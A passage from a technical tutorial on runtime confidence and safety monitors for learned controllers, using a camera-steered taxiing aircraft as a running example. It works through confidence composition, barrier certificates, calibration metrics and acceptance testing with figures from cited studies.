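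Keller and colleagues compared their distance score with seven others on ten simulated household tasks. Four of the seven measured disagreement between two controllers, and the other three measured entropy or a similar quantity from a single controller. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between uncertainty and failure was 0.77 and 0.75 for two versions of the distance score, 0.75 for the best disagreement score, and between −0.14 and 0.43 for the three entropy-type scores. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of computation with the faster distance version and 38.8 minutes with the best disagreement score.

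A score that used only the number of training demonstrations for each task reached 0.82, so the high correlations mostly reflected which tasks the training had covered. Within a task, the scores were little better than chance, with a failed run scoring higher than a successful one in 55% to 61% of comparisons. Deliberately disturbing the inputs, for example by blacking out a camera, raised this to between 75% and 79%.

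The study's most useful result for diagnosis came from separate distance scores for each input. Blacking out the wrist camera raised only that camera's score. The score for the robot's state detected every 3 cm shift in the robot's reported position, while one of the two overall scores detected none. But none of the separate scores changed when the instruction came from another task and named objects absent from the scene, because each input was familiar by itself. Only scores that covered the inputs together detected the mismatch.

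An unfamiliar input may not have caused the violation. Some disturbances that their detector caught almost perfectly reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, and others reduced it to zero. Römer and colleagues try to avoid alarms about harmless unfamiliar inputs by raising an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the action entropy is high. On the taxiing aircraft, that rule would miss the shadow if the network steered straight ahead with low entropy. The recorder should store the two scores separately, whatever rule the alarm uses.

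### Choosing a method

For the taxiing aircraft, a distance score with a conformal p-value is a sensible default. An ensemble is also worth adding, because five copies of a network with 32 hidden units take very little compute to run. The builder should still keep the independent position estimate, because it shows the drift even if every confidence score looks normal. The builder should also test any chosen method's percentages before anyone relies on them.

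| Method | Access needed | Computing cost | Commands | Question it can help answer after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities and entropy | Outputs only; retraining to add a spread σ | Almost none, or one run per sample | Discrete, or continuous with σ or sampling | Were several commands plausible according to the network? |
| Ensemble | Training data and the means to retrain | One run per network | Both | Did the training data leave this command open? |
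| Bayesian estimate or dropout | Weights; training data for the Bayesian estimate | Low for small networks; about 30 runs for dropout | Both | Did the command depend on poorly determined weights? |
| Distance from training data | Internal values and training inputs | Low | Both | Was the input unfamiliar, and which sensor did it come from? |
| Conformal p-value | Any score above and a calibration set | Almost none beyond the score | Both | How rare is such a score in ordinary operation? |
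| Martingale with cumulative sum | A stream of p-values | Almost none beyond the p-values | Both | When did the inputs become persistently strange? |

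## Confidence that the system will stay safe

A monitor that decides when to call in the backup controller needs safety confidence as well as decision confidence, because the aircraft's safety doesn't depend only on whether the current steering command is right. On the centreline, a large error of 5° that lasts for one camera frame does no harm, because it turns the taxiing aircraft's nose by only about half a degree and the next good command corrects it. For the aircraft from the first section, which is 4.9 m off the line and points 10° outward, even a correct command would come too late.

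### Combining confidence in the assumptions of a proof

While the aircraft is moving, nobody can be certain that the assumptions of its safety proof hold, but a monitor can estimate how likely each one is. Ruchkin and colleagues build safety confidence from such estimates, in a method they call confidence composition:

1. Engineers verify a model of the system, including the network, and write down the assumptions under which the proof succeeds.
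2. They build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that it holds, and calibrate it on runs where they know the truth.
3. They combine the probabilities with a formula that follows the logic of the proof.

Suppose the proof for the taxiing aircraft assumes that the network's steering angle is within 1° of the correct one and that the brakes can slow the aircraft at 2 m/s². The monitors for these assumptions estimate the probabilities that they hold as 0.95 and 0.90, respectively. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

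The two assumptions may well not be independent, since rain both hides the markings and makes the taxiway slippery. In the worst case the failures never overlap, so the 5% and the 10% add up to 15%, and the probability that both assumptions hold is 0.85. In the best case the 5% falls entirely within the 10%, and the probability is 0.90. Dependence makes little difference here, but it makes more as the list of assumptions grows. With six assumptions at 0.95 each, the product is 0.74, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95.

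The lower bound of 0.85 depends on the accuracy of the two numbers used to calculate it. If the steering monitor reports 0.95 when 0.80 would be right, the correct bound is 0.70. Such an overestimate could occur in the shadow example if the monitor passed on the network's own decision confidence of 99%. A better monitor would calculate the correct angle, −3.1°, from the independent position estimate and compare it with the command of 0°.

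Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined value is close to the true chance of safety under three conditions. Real behaviour that the model can't reproduce must rarely be safe, behaviour that breaks the assumptions must rarely be safe, and the combined monitor must be well calibrated to the assumptions. The errors add up. If the first two kinds of behaviour are safe at most 2% and 6% of the time, and the monitor is off by 5 percentage points on average, the combined value differs from the true chance of safety by at most 13 points on average.

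The confidence is accurate when the system usually fails after an assumption breaks. If the aircraft stays on the taxiway anyway, a low confidence was too pessimistic. A builder who only wants to avoid overstating safety can drop the first two conditions. They need only a valid proof and a combined monitor that doesn't overstate the confidence that the assumptions hold.

The experiments used two simulated systems. One was a car too weak to climb a hill directly, so it had to gain speed on the opposite slope. It counted as safe if it reached the top within 110 steps. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds and had a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin. For each system, one monitor checked whether the proof covered its state (for the car, its starting position and sensor errors), and another checked whether its recent motion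 matched the model.

In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a safe case gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of safety and the observed frequency of safe outcomes.

| Confidence used | Car: ranking score | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
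|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped with the car. With the underwater vehicle, the product was barely better than the state monitor alone. Logistic regression did slightly better than the product there, but it requires recordings of both monitors running together, whereas separate teams can develop the monitors if the product is used.

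With an average error of 11 to 13 points, a reported 95% cannot be treated as precise. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to make the errors err on the side of caution by penalising overconfidence during calibration. On the underwater vehicle, the product then stopped overstating safety, but its average error rose to 31 points. On the car, its worst overstatement stayed at about 18 points because the motion monitor's highest values had become less cautious. The researchers suggest using such confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety, which seems right on these figures.

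The separate probabilities are more useful for diagnosis than their product. A combined confidence of 0.45 could come from 0.50 for the steering and 0.90 for the brakes, or the reverse, and an investigator would examine a different part of the aircraft in each case.

The record should also include which assumptions mattered at the time. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues list six assumptions for an underwater vehicle, including that its detector misses no obstacles and that it reports no obstacles that aren't there. The first matters only when the detector reports no obstacle, and the second only when it reports one. (The paper's printed formula reverses these two, but the explanation beside it is correct.) The researchers also warn that assumptions about one component tend to fail together.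 A blurry sonar image can cause missed obstacles, false ones and wrong distances at once, so three low confidence values may have a single cause. They expect this structure to help identify causes, but had not yet tested it.

### Predicting the outcome from images

Confidence composition needs a proof, which may not exist for a large camera-based network. Mao and colleagues instead train a predictor on windows of recent images and controller commands. Each window is labelled with whether the system was safe a fixed number of frames later.

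In their composite design, an encoder compresses each image into a short code, a forecaster extends the sequence of codes into the future, and an evaluator assesses whether the forecast is safe. A simpler design makes this assessment directly from the images. The composite design is better for diagnosis because engineers can often turn a forecast code back into an image to see what the monitor predicted.

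The evaluator's raw output is usually a poor estimate of the probability that the system will stay safe. Mao and colleagues try several standard corrections on separate data and keep the one with the smallest calibration error. They use conformal prediction to add a margin of error to the corrected probability. The margin averaged 9 percentage points for a simulated racing car, 4 for a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and 6 for small physical cars. A prediction of 90% for the racing car would typically become "between 81% and 99%". The margin applies to the average of a group of similar predictions, so it doesn't guarantee the outcome of any single run.

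The table gives the results for their most elaborate composite predictor at the longest horizon on each system.

| System | Safe means | Horizon | Calibration error before correction | Calibration error after | Unsafe cases labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | On the track | 180 frames | 0.05 | Below 0.001 | 36% |
| Pole on a cart | Within 6° of upright | 30 frames | 0.26 | 0.01 | 28% |
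| Physical car | In the right-hand lane | 90 frames | 0.22 | 0.15 | 42% |

In simulation, the probabilities were well calibrated even though the yes-or-no labels were poor. On the physical cars, a large error remained after the correction, but the simplest predictor did better, with a corrected error of 0.07 and equally good labels at 60 and 90 frames. Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors are better at long horizons, but their figures support this mainly for the racing car.

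Formally, the predictor estimates whether the system will be safe at one future frame, not at every frame until then. A car that leaves the track and returns by that frame would count as safe. A taxiing monitor should therefore predict safety at several horizons, perhaps 2, 5 and 10 seconds, and record all the predictions. At 20 frames a second, 10 seconds is 200 frames, slightly beyond the longest horizon in these tests.

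Training also requires many examples of violations. The physical cars needed more than 10,000 labelled images, which took 5 to 10 hours of work. That is manageable for a toy-sized car, but driving an aircraft off a taxiway thousands of times is impractical, so most of the unsafe examples would have to come from a simulator.

Forecast images can look unlike real ones, which makes the evaluator less reliable. Mao and colleagues reduce this problem by altering each image in several ways and adjusting the evaluator's weights until its answers for the altered versions agree. On unusual forecasts for the racing car, the share of unsafe images that the evaluator labelled safe fell from 53% to 7%. The method makes results harder to replay because the weights depend on the image and on random alterations. A recorder would have to store the random seeds along with the result.

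A shadow that misleads the controller may also mislead this predictor, because both use the same camera. The predictor has the advantage that it uses many frames, which show the line moving sideways, but it may not detect this drift unless its training included similar ones.

Another approach deliberately overestimates the risk where data are scarce. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a model that lists possible situations and the probabilities of moving between them. One of their examples is an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. Each probability is a range, which is wide for rarely seen situations, and the monitor calculates the highest risk the ranges allow. In a test with two robots, a version with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the version with ranges almost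 never did.

The same model also gives the lowest possible risk, so an investigator could look at the range between the lowest and highest. A range of 55% to 60% means the situation was dangerous, while a range of 5% to 60% means the designers had too little data to know. However, the method works poorly on large models. Learning didn't finish within 12 hours for the largest airport model, and for the second largest, every method's estimates were far from the ideal.

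### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state whose value proves that the system will probably, or certainly, not leave a safe region. In the version for systems with random disturbances, the function B must meet three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region.
- On average, B does not rise from one step to the next.

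The probability of ever leaving the safe region is then at most the starting value of B. If B starts at 0.02 and its average never rises, it can reach 1 in at most 2% of runs.

For the taxiing aircraft, a certificate fits on one line. Let p be the offset in metres and s the sideways speed in metres per second:

B = (p² + 3.87s²) / 25

B is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the aircraft is 5 m or more from the line. For the third condition, assume small angles and continuous steering. The steering law from the first section then gives a sideways acceleration of −0.258p − 0.88s, and B changes at a rate of −0.27s² per second, which is never positive. (The factor 3.87 is 1/0.258, chosen so that the other terms cancel.)

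An aircraft 3 m right of the line and pointing 2° further right has B = 0.38. With correct steering and no disturbances, B cannot exceed this value, so the aircraft never gets more than 3.1 m from the line. It drifted to 3.35 m in the earlier calculation because the steering changed only once a second. For the aircraft at 4.9 m pointing 10° outward, B is 1.43, so the certificate does not guarantee that it will stay safe.

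If the shadow leads the network to steer straight ahead, B rises to 0.47 after one second, 0.57 after two and 0.67 after three. The third condition fails at the first wrong command, more than five seconds before the aircraft crosses the limit. This calculation does not use the network's own confidence.

Few systems are this simple, so engineers often train a second network as the certificate. This network can satisfy the certificate's conditions on all its training data but violate them elsewhere. Even a valid certificate can stop applying when the system changes, for instance when a tyre loses pressure. A monitor that uses a learned certificate therefore also checks that the conditions still hold during the current run.

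### Checking a certificate just ahead of the system

Proving the conditions for every possible state can take too long, and most of that work concerns states the system will never visit. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check only the states the system could reach soon. Their B has the opposite sign, so it is negative in unsafe states, and the certified region ends where B = 0.

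At each step, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen horizon. This requires a model of the motion and the limits on the commands, but no access to the controller. If the region contains an unsafe state, the monitor finds a nearby point where B = 0 and checks the certificate's conditions around it. The certificate network is piecewise linear, so the check reduces to a set of linear inequalities within each piece. If the conditions fail in any piece, the monitor triggers the backup.

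The prediction horizon should be at least as long as the backup needs to make the system safe. The taxiing aircraft takes 5.5 seconds to stop, including the half-second delay. To guarantee a timely warning, the monitor must look ahead 5.5 seconds plus two observation intervals, and finish the calculation within one interval. At 20 observations a second, it has to check the next 5.6 seconds in less than 50 milliseconds.

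Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite that had to stay within another satellite's line of sight while approaching it. Full verification of an eight-layer certificate produced no result in two hours. The local check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the satellite's control interval of 100 milliseconds.

They also used a 16-layer certificate that full verification had already shown to be invalid. The monitor found a fault in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An invalid certificate can therefore be good enough for much of a system's operation, and finding no fault is little evidence about states beyond the period checked.

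A warning doesn't mean that the system was about to leave the safe region, because the monitor checks everything the permitted commands could do, not just what the controller will do. Near the edge of the certified region, however, the backup may not always react in time, as Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge. When the check fails, it gives an investigator unusually specific information about which small set of states is involved and which condition fails there.

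### Accumulating evidence against a certificate

With random disturbances, B sometimes rises even if the certificate is valid, so a single rise proves nothing. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, add up the evidence over a run, with the same kind of betting score that the Vanderbilt detectors use for camera images. The score M starts at 1, and at each step the monitor updates it:

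M ← M × (1 + λ × change in B)

The bet λ is never negative and depends only on earlier steps. It is larger when B has recently been rising steadily, and zero when B has mostly been falling. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so M doesn't either. The chance that M ever reaches 20 during a run is then at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. The method needs no model of the system and no calibration set, but it needs the state to calculate B.

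To keep M from becoming negative, λ must not exceed 1/B. If B rises steadily, M can therefore grow at most by a factor of B's final value divided by its value when the rise began. A builder should work out this limit before relying on the method. When the shadow reaches the taxiing aircraft 3 m from the line, B rises from 0.38 to about 1, so M reaches 2.6 at most, and a monitor with a threshold of 20 does not raise an alarm as the aircraft leaves the taxiway. If the same drift starts 0.5 m from the line, B starts at 0.03 and M reaches 20 when the aircraft is about 3.7 m out, just before the 3.95 m point by which the backup must take over.

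Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm with a large pre-trained controller. The arm was safe as long as it stayed inside a box-shaped workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the controller's commands by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force, and tested each one on three tasks from ten starting positions. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes.

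| 180 runs with faults | Without the stop | With the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Arm left the workspace | 83 | 19 |
| Arm completed the task | 12 | 10 |

The monitor raised no alarm in 30 runs without faults. This is encouraging, because Cao and colleagues used a threshold that was lower early in the run, for which their formula guarantees only that at most 27% of runs have false alarms. A constant threshold limits this to 10%, but with it the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19.

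In the remaining 19 exits, evidence accumulated too slowly. Typically, a strong push or a large rotation took the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before M had grown large enough. A builder who expects faults this fast also needs a direct check on the safety margin and the speed towards the limit, which can trigger the backup without any statistics.

At least 54 of the 137 alarms in the 180 faulty runs came in runs that would have stayed safe, since only 83 of the runs led to an exit without the stop. With the weaker push, the monitor raised an alarm in half of the runs even though the arm never left the workspace. An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system, not a prediction that the system will become unsafe, so Cao and colleagues don't count these alarms as errors, though an operator who has to restart the robot may.

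In this test, the certificate used 134 exact values from the simulator, including the positions of all the objects. A real robot would have to estimate many of these values, and errors in the estimates could make B rise or hide a rise.

### What each method offers an investigator

| Method | What to record | Question it can help answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence composition | The probability of each assumption, and which assumptions mattered | Which assumption failed? | An assumption that nobody listed |
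| Prediction from images | The predicted chance of safety at several horizons | When did a violation become likely? | Situations unlike the training data |
| Local certificate check | The states that failed the check, and the condition they broke | Where is the certificate wrong? | Anything beyond the horizon |
| Accumulated evidence | B, λ and M at every step | When did the system stop behaving as the certificate requires? | Fast exits, and drifts that start when B is already high |

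The two certificate methods differ in how precisely they locate a fault. Henzinger and colleagues' check can show whether the certified region contains unsafe states or the system could cross the region's boundary. An alarm from Cao and colleagues' monitor always concerns the third condition, that B does not rise on average, because the first two hold by construction.

Neither identifies the physical cause. If the taxiing aircraft's steering motor jams in the straight-ahead position, B rises exactly as it does with the shadow. The robot arm's monitor likewise responded to both rotated commands and a push on the hand. To tell such cases apart, an investigator needs the assumption monitors, or at least the commanded and actual steering angles from the violation report.

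A hand-written certificate with a few assumption monitors suits the taxiing aircraft, because the monitor already has an independent estimate of the offset and heading. The recorder should store B even if the alarm uses M. In the drift from 3 m, M never reaches its threshold, but the record of B still shows the second when the steering went wrong. Prediction from images is a better option for a robot that has only a camera, provided its builder can collect enough failures to train the predictor.

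## Testing whether a confidence value can be trusted

A single run can't show whether a probability was correct. If the monitor reports a 97% chance of staying on the taxiway and the aircraft then leaves it, the figure may have been wrong, or this may have been one of the 3% of cases in which the aircraft was expected to leave. A test needs many runs and a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing which confidence value to use from each run. A monitor that updates its safety confidence 20 times a second will often report a low value just before a violation, so without such a rule a tester could make it look good or bad by choosing the moment. The examples below use one value from each run, reported as the aircraft passes a fixed point and covering the rest of the run.

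### The measures, on ten runs

Suppose the monitor reports 0.9 on five runs, all of which stay safe, and 0.5 on five others, of which two stay safe.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the runs into groups by reported confidence, then averages the gaps between confidence and outcome:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − c_b|

Here N is the number of runs, and group b has n_b runs, an average confidence of c_b and a share f_b of safe outcomes. In the example, ECE = 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.1. The formula counts both gaps equally, although 0.9 understated the share of safe outcomes and 0.5 overstated it. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore define a conservative calibration error, which is the largest overstatement at any confidence level.

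The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a violation:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The example gives (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.13, and lower is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the ranking score used in the tests of confidence composition. It is the fraction of pairs of one safe and one unsafe run in which the safe run has the higher confidence value, with each tie counted as half. Seven safe and three unsafe runs make 21 pairs. The safe run has the higher value in 15 of them and ties in 6, so the AUROC is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86.

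A builder needs more than one of these measures. A monitor that reported 0.7 on all ten runs would have a perfect ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be 0.21 and its AUROC 0.5, no better than guessing. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *VLAConf* when they estimated whether a simulated robot would complete its task. A constant forecast had the lowest ECE of four methods, 0.017, but an AUROC of 0.500. Their own method had a higher ECE, 0.062, but a better AUROC, 0.876, and a better Brier score, 0.068 against 0.094.

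*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) also uses log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A violation after a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.3 to the log-loss sum. At a confidence of 0.999, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the log-loss penalty triples to 6.9.

### Alarms and warning time

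Once the builder sets an alarm threshold, they can also measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe runs that trigger an alarm. With a threshold of 0.8, the alarm in the example goes off on two of the seven safe runs, a false-alarm rate of 29%, and catches all three violations.

Warning time is the time from the alarm to the violation. At 10 m/s, the taxiing aircraft covers its 30 m stopping distance in three seconds. If it is drifting in a straight line, an alarm less than three seconds before it would cross the limit is too late. The share of violations with at least three seconds' warning is therefore more useful than the average warning time, because a few very early alarms can raise the average even when many alarms are late.

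*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a robot's failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the start of the failure. This rule is stricter than most earlier tests, but it would still accept an alarm one second before the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The paper's failure times are also approximate, because an AI model estimated them from video. A builder who tests against a 5 m limit can time alarms against a much clearer event, the moment the aircraft crosses that limit.

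A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a simple detector on a robot controller's internal values. It separated the steps just before a failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. With a threshold set on runs with unaltered images, it still raised 3.32 separate warnings per run on those same runs. (Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed in a sizeable share of its runs even with unaltered images.)

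Alarms also become less informative as violations become rarer. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that an alarm is real:

P(violation | alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of runs with a violation, D the share of violations that trigger an alarm, and F the false-alarm rate. The robots tested failed often, and the method guaranteed that at least 58% to 71% of alarms were real, depending on the chosen targets. If the aircraft leaves the taxiway once in 1,000 runs, and its monitor catches 90% of violations with a 5% false-alarm rate, fewer than 2% of alarms are real. That is acceptable only if each alarm causes little disruption, such as a brief stop.

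### Which measures matter for what

The false-alarm rate and the share of violations preceded by enough warning matter most when a confidence value is used to trigger the backup controller. Calibration matters mainly near the threshold. If the alarm sounds whenever confidence is below 0.9, a value of 0.3 that should be 0.5 still triggers it, but a value of 0.95 that should be 0.8 suppresses it.

Underconfidence can also cause harm. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) studies robots that plan their paths using estimated collision risks. Overconfident estimates lead to collisions, and underconfident ones can make the robot freeze. Extreme underconfidence can even make it drive unsafely. If the predictor spreads a pedestrian's possible positions over a very wide area, the estimated risk at any one place falls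 below the threshold and the robot keeps driving.

An investigator relies more on calibration because the confidence value itself is evidence. AUROC indicates whether a low value before a violation is informative. If the monitor raises false alarms in 29% of safe runs, an alarm before a violation is weak evidence that it had detected the cause.

### Violations at high confidence

A perfectly calibrated monitor can still report a confidence of 0.999 on a run that violates the limit. If a fleet makes 100,000 runs, with a calibrated confidence of 0.999 on 99,000 of them and 0.90 on the other 1,000, we should expect about 99 violations in the first group and 100 in the second.

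| Safety confidence | Runs | Chance of a violation | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99,000 | 0.1% | 99 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

About half of all violations occur in runs with a confidence of 0.999, because almost all runs have that confidence. One such violation does not show that the monitor is miscalibrated. The monitor is still useful, because a run at 0.90 is a hundred times as likely to end in a violation as a run at 0.999.

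Too many violations in confident runs would show that the confidence value can't be trusted. If 99 are expected, chance alone would produce 120 or more only about 2% of the time, and 150 would be practically impossible. The same test works for a smaller fleet. In 1,000 runs at 0.999, one violation is expected and two are unremarkable, but four or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A violation within the first ten such runs would also be suspicious, since the probability of one is only 1%. An investigator therefore needs to know how many confident runs ended safely, which is another reason to keep data from ordinary runs.

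Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor tool for this check. If the 0.999 group had 200 violations instead of the expected 100, ECE would still be only 0.001. Comparing the expected and observed numbers of violations in each group makes the error obvious.

The total can also be right while the confidence is wrong under particular conditions. Suppose 10% of the 0.999 runs take place in the afternoon, but 60 of the 99 violations do. The afternoon rate is then 0.6%, so the monitor should have reported about 0.994, while the rate at other times is only 0.04%. This breakdown would be much more useful for diagnosis than the overall figure, because it points to the light as a possible cause. But an investigator who compares dozens of conditions will find some that stand out by chance, and should check any pattern on later runs.

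### How much a test can establish

Good controllers rarely violate their limits, which makes their monitors hard to test. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, so 3,000 runs without a violation give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n runs without a violation give an upper bound of about 3/n at this confidence level. A single violation in the 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%.

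Supporting a claim of one violation in ten million runs this way would take 30 million runs without a violation, under the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Simulation can supply large numbers of runs, but the result then also depends on how well the simulator reproduces details such as shadows and dirty lenses.

The runs must also be independent, so the 3,000 frames that the taxiing aircraft records in two and a half minutes don't count as 3,000 runs. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tests a method of estimating a taxiing aircraft's position, the kind of estimate the example monitor depends on. Its calibration test pools 100 time steps from each of 60 runs and finds an ECE of 0.094, with large position errors more common than the method's uncertainty estimates implied. The 6,000 time steps are useful for measuring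 typical errors, but there are only 60 runs for measuring rare events, and 60 runs without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of almost 5%.

Separate runs can be nearly identical. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested their detector on different runs that began from the same simulator states, so they warn that their results don't measure prediction on new runs. They recommend testing with new starting states and random seeds, and calculating error margins by resampling whole runs instead of single steps.

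### When conditions change

Even a thorough test covers only the conditions it sampled. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) measured how calibration changes in a model that views images of a robot's attempt at a task and estimates the probability that the attempt succeeded. The model makes this estimate after the attempt, so it isn't a live monitor, but the change in calibration is relevant to live monitors too.

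| Test | Attempts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar type of robot | 268 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.993 |
| Labs and robots absent from its robot training | 459 | 0.148 | 0.162 | 0.890 |

ECE more than quadrupled, but the model still ranked successes above failures fairly well. Such a monitor might still rank risks usefully, but an alarm threshold of 0.9 would no longer correspond to the same success rate as in the original test. Chen advises against taking the probabilities at face value in new settings.

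False-alarm guarantees also hold less often on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues set alarm thresholds in 14 simulated experiments. A standard conformal method kept the false-alarm rate below its target in 57% to 71% of the experiments on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new tasks. Their own method sets targets for both false alarms and early detection, and gives no threshold when the calibration data can't support them. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. For a builder, finding this out before deployment is much better than using a threshold that fails unnoticed. In the remaining experiments, the method met the false-alarm target every time on familiar tasks and 40% to 86% of the time on new ones.

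Recalibrating on data from the old conditions doesn't make confidence values reliable under new ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), recalibrating a satellite image classifier on clear images left its ECE under heavy cloud essentially unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before. Huang and colleagues obtained low ECEs, between 0.020 and 0.043, on altered versions of their robot tasks, but they first recalibrated on labelled runs from each altered version. For the taxiing aircraft, the equivalent would be recalibrating on afternoon runs with known outcomes, including some violations.

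The controller can also change the conditions. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes how the same risk score corresponds to a higher true chance of a violation when a learned controller runs an electricity grid closer to its limits. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes what happens when engineers use calibration data to make a vehicle or robot more cautious. Others around it react to the new behaviour, so the data no longer represent the situations it meets.

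### A better controller can weaken its monitor

The earlier estimate of how often the aircraft breaks its limit assumed that the monitor and backup fail once in 10,000 demands, whatever the network does. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this kind of assumption in a driving simulator. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove the car, while a separate monitor with no learned parts used lidar to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking.

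The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. They first let the network drive without the monitor and recorded its actions. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running and allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of those crashes it prevented.

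The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training. The monitor was identical throughout.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
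| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when driving alone, but 18% more often with the monitor. Averaged over the traffic levels, the fifth version with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per km. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured on the second version still applied would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

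Training can reduce a network's dangerous errors but increase the number that the monitor misses, because it changes the mix of mistakes. Suppose the taxiing network makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 runs. Eight are slow drifts that the monitor catches, and two are sharp turns that it doesn't. Further training leaves one slow drift and three sharp turns. The network now makes four dangerous errors instead of ten, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway three times instead of twice.

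Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that this can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and unnecessary braking by the monitor couldn't cause a crash in their set-up. They give no error margins. The fall in coverage is large and appears at every traffic level, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the small increase in crashes in default traffic could be. The monitor also helped every version of the network, so the study doesn't support removing monitors. It means that a builder can't test a new controller alone and reuse the old monitor's figures. The two need to be tested together after every change, which takes considerably more work.

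### An acceptance procedure

A builder, or someone judging a builder's monitor, can combine these points into one procedure:

1. Write down the claim before testing. It should state the safety property, the period the confidence covers, the moment at which the tester reads it and the operating conditions. It should also set limits for false alarms and overconfidence, and the warning time that the backup needs.
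2. Divide the data by whole runs, with separate sets for training, calibration and the final test. Use different days and starting positions for the final test, and don't adjust anything after seeing its results.
3. Collect enough violations to measure. If the simulator produces shadows in half the test runs but they occur in 1% of real ones, weight the runs accordingly before calculating calibration or the chance that an alarm is real.
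4. In each confidence group, compare the expected number of violations with the observed number. Check that the Brier score beats that of a constant forecast, and report AUROC, the false-alarm rate and the share of violations with enough warning. Give error margins based on the number of runs.
5. Repeat step 4 for each important condition, such as afternoon light or a wet taxiway. Where the monitor fails, either forbid operation there or recalibrate with runs from that condition and test again on fresh ones.
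6. Run the controller, monitor and backup together in a closed loop, and count the violations that remain. If there are none, state the 3/n bound instead of claiming a rate of zero.
7. Store the versions of the model, monitor and calibration data with the results. In service, keep comparing expected and observed violations, and do the same for interventions by the backup.
8. After every change to the model, recalibrate the monitor and repeat steps 2 to 6 with new runs. Old recordings are not enough, because the new controller would have steered the aircraft to different places. Changes to the camera or the alarm threshold also require a new test.

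## Finding what caused the violation

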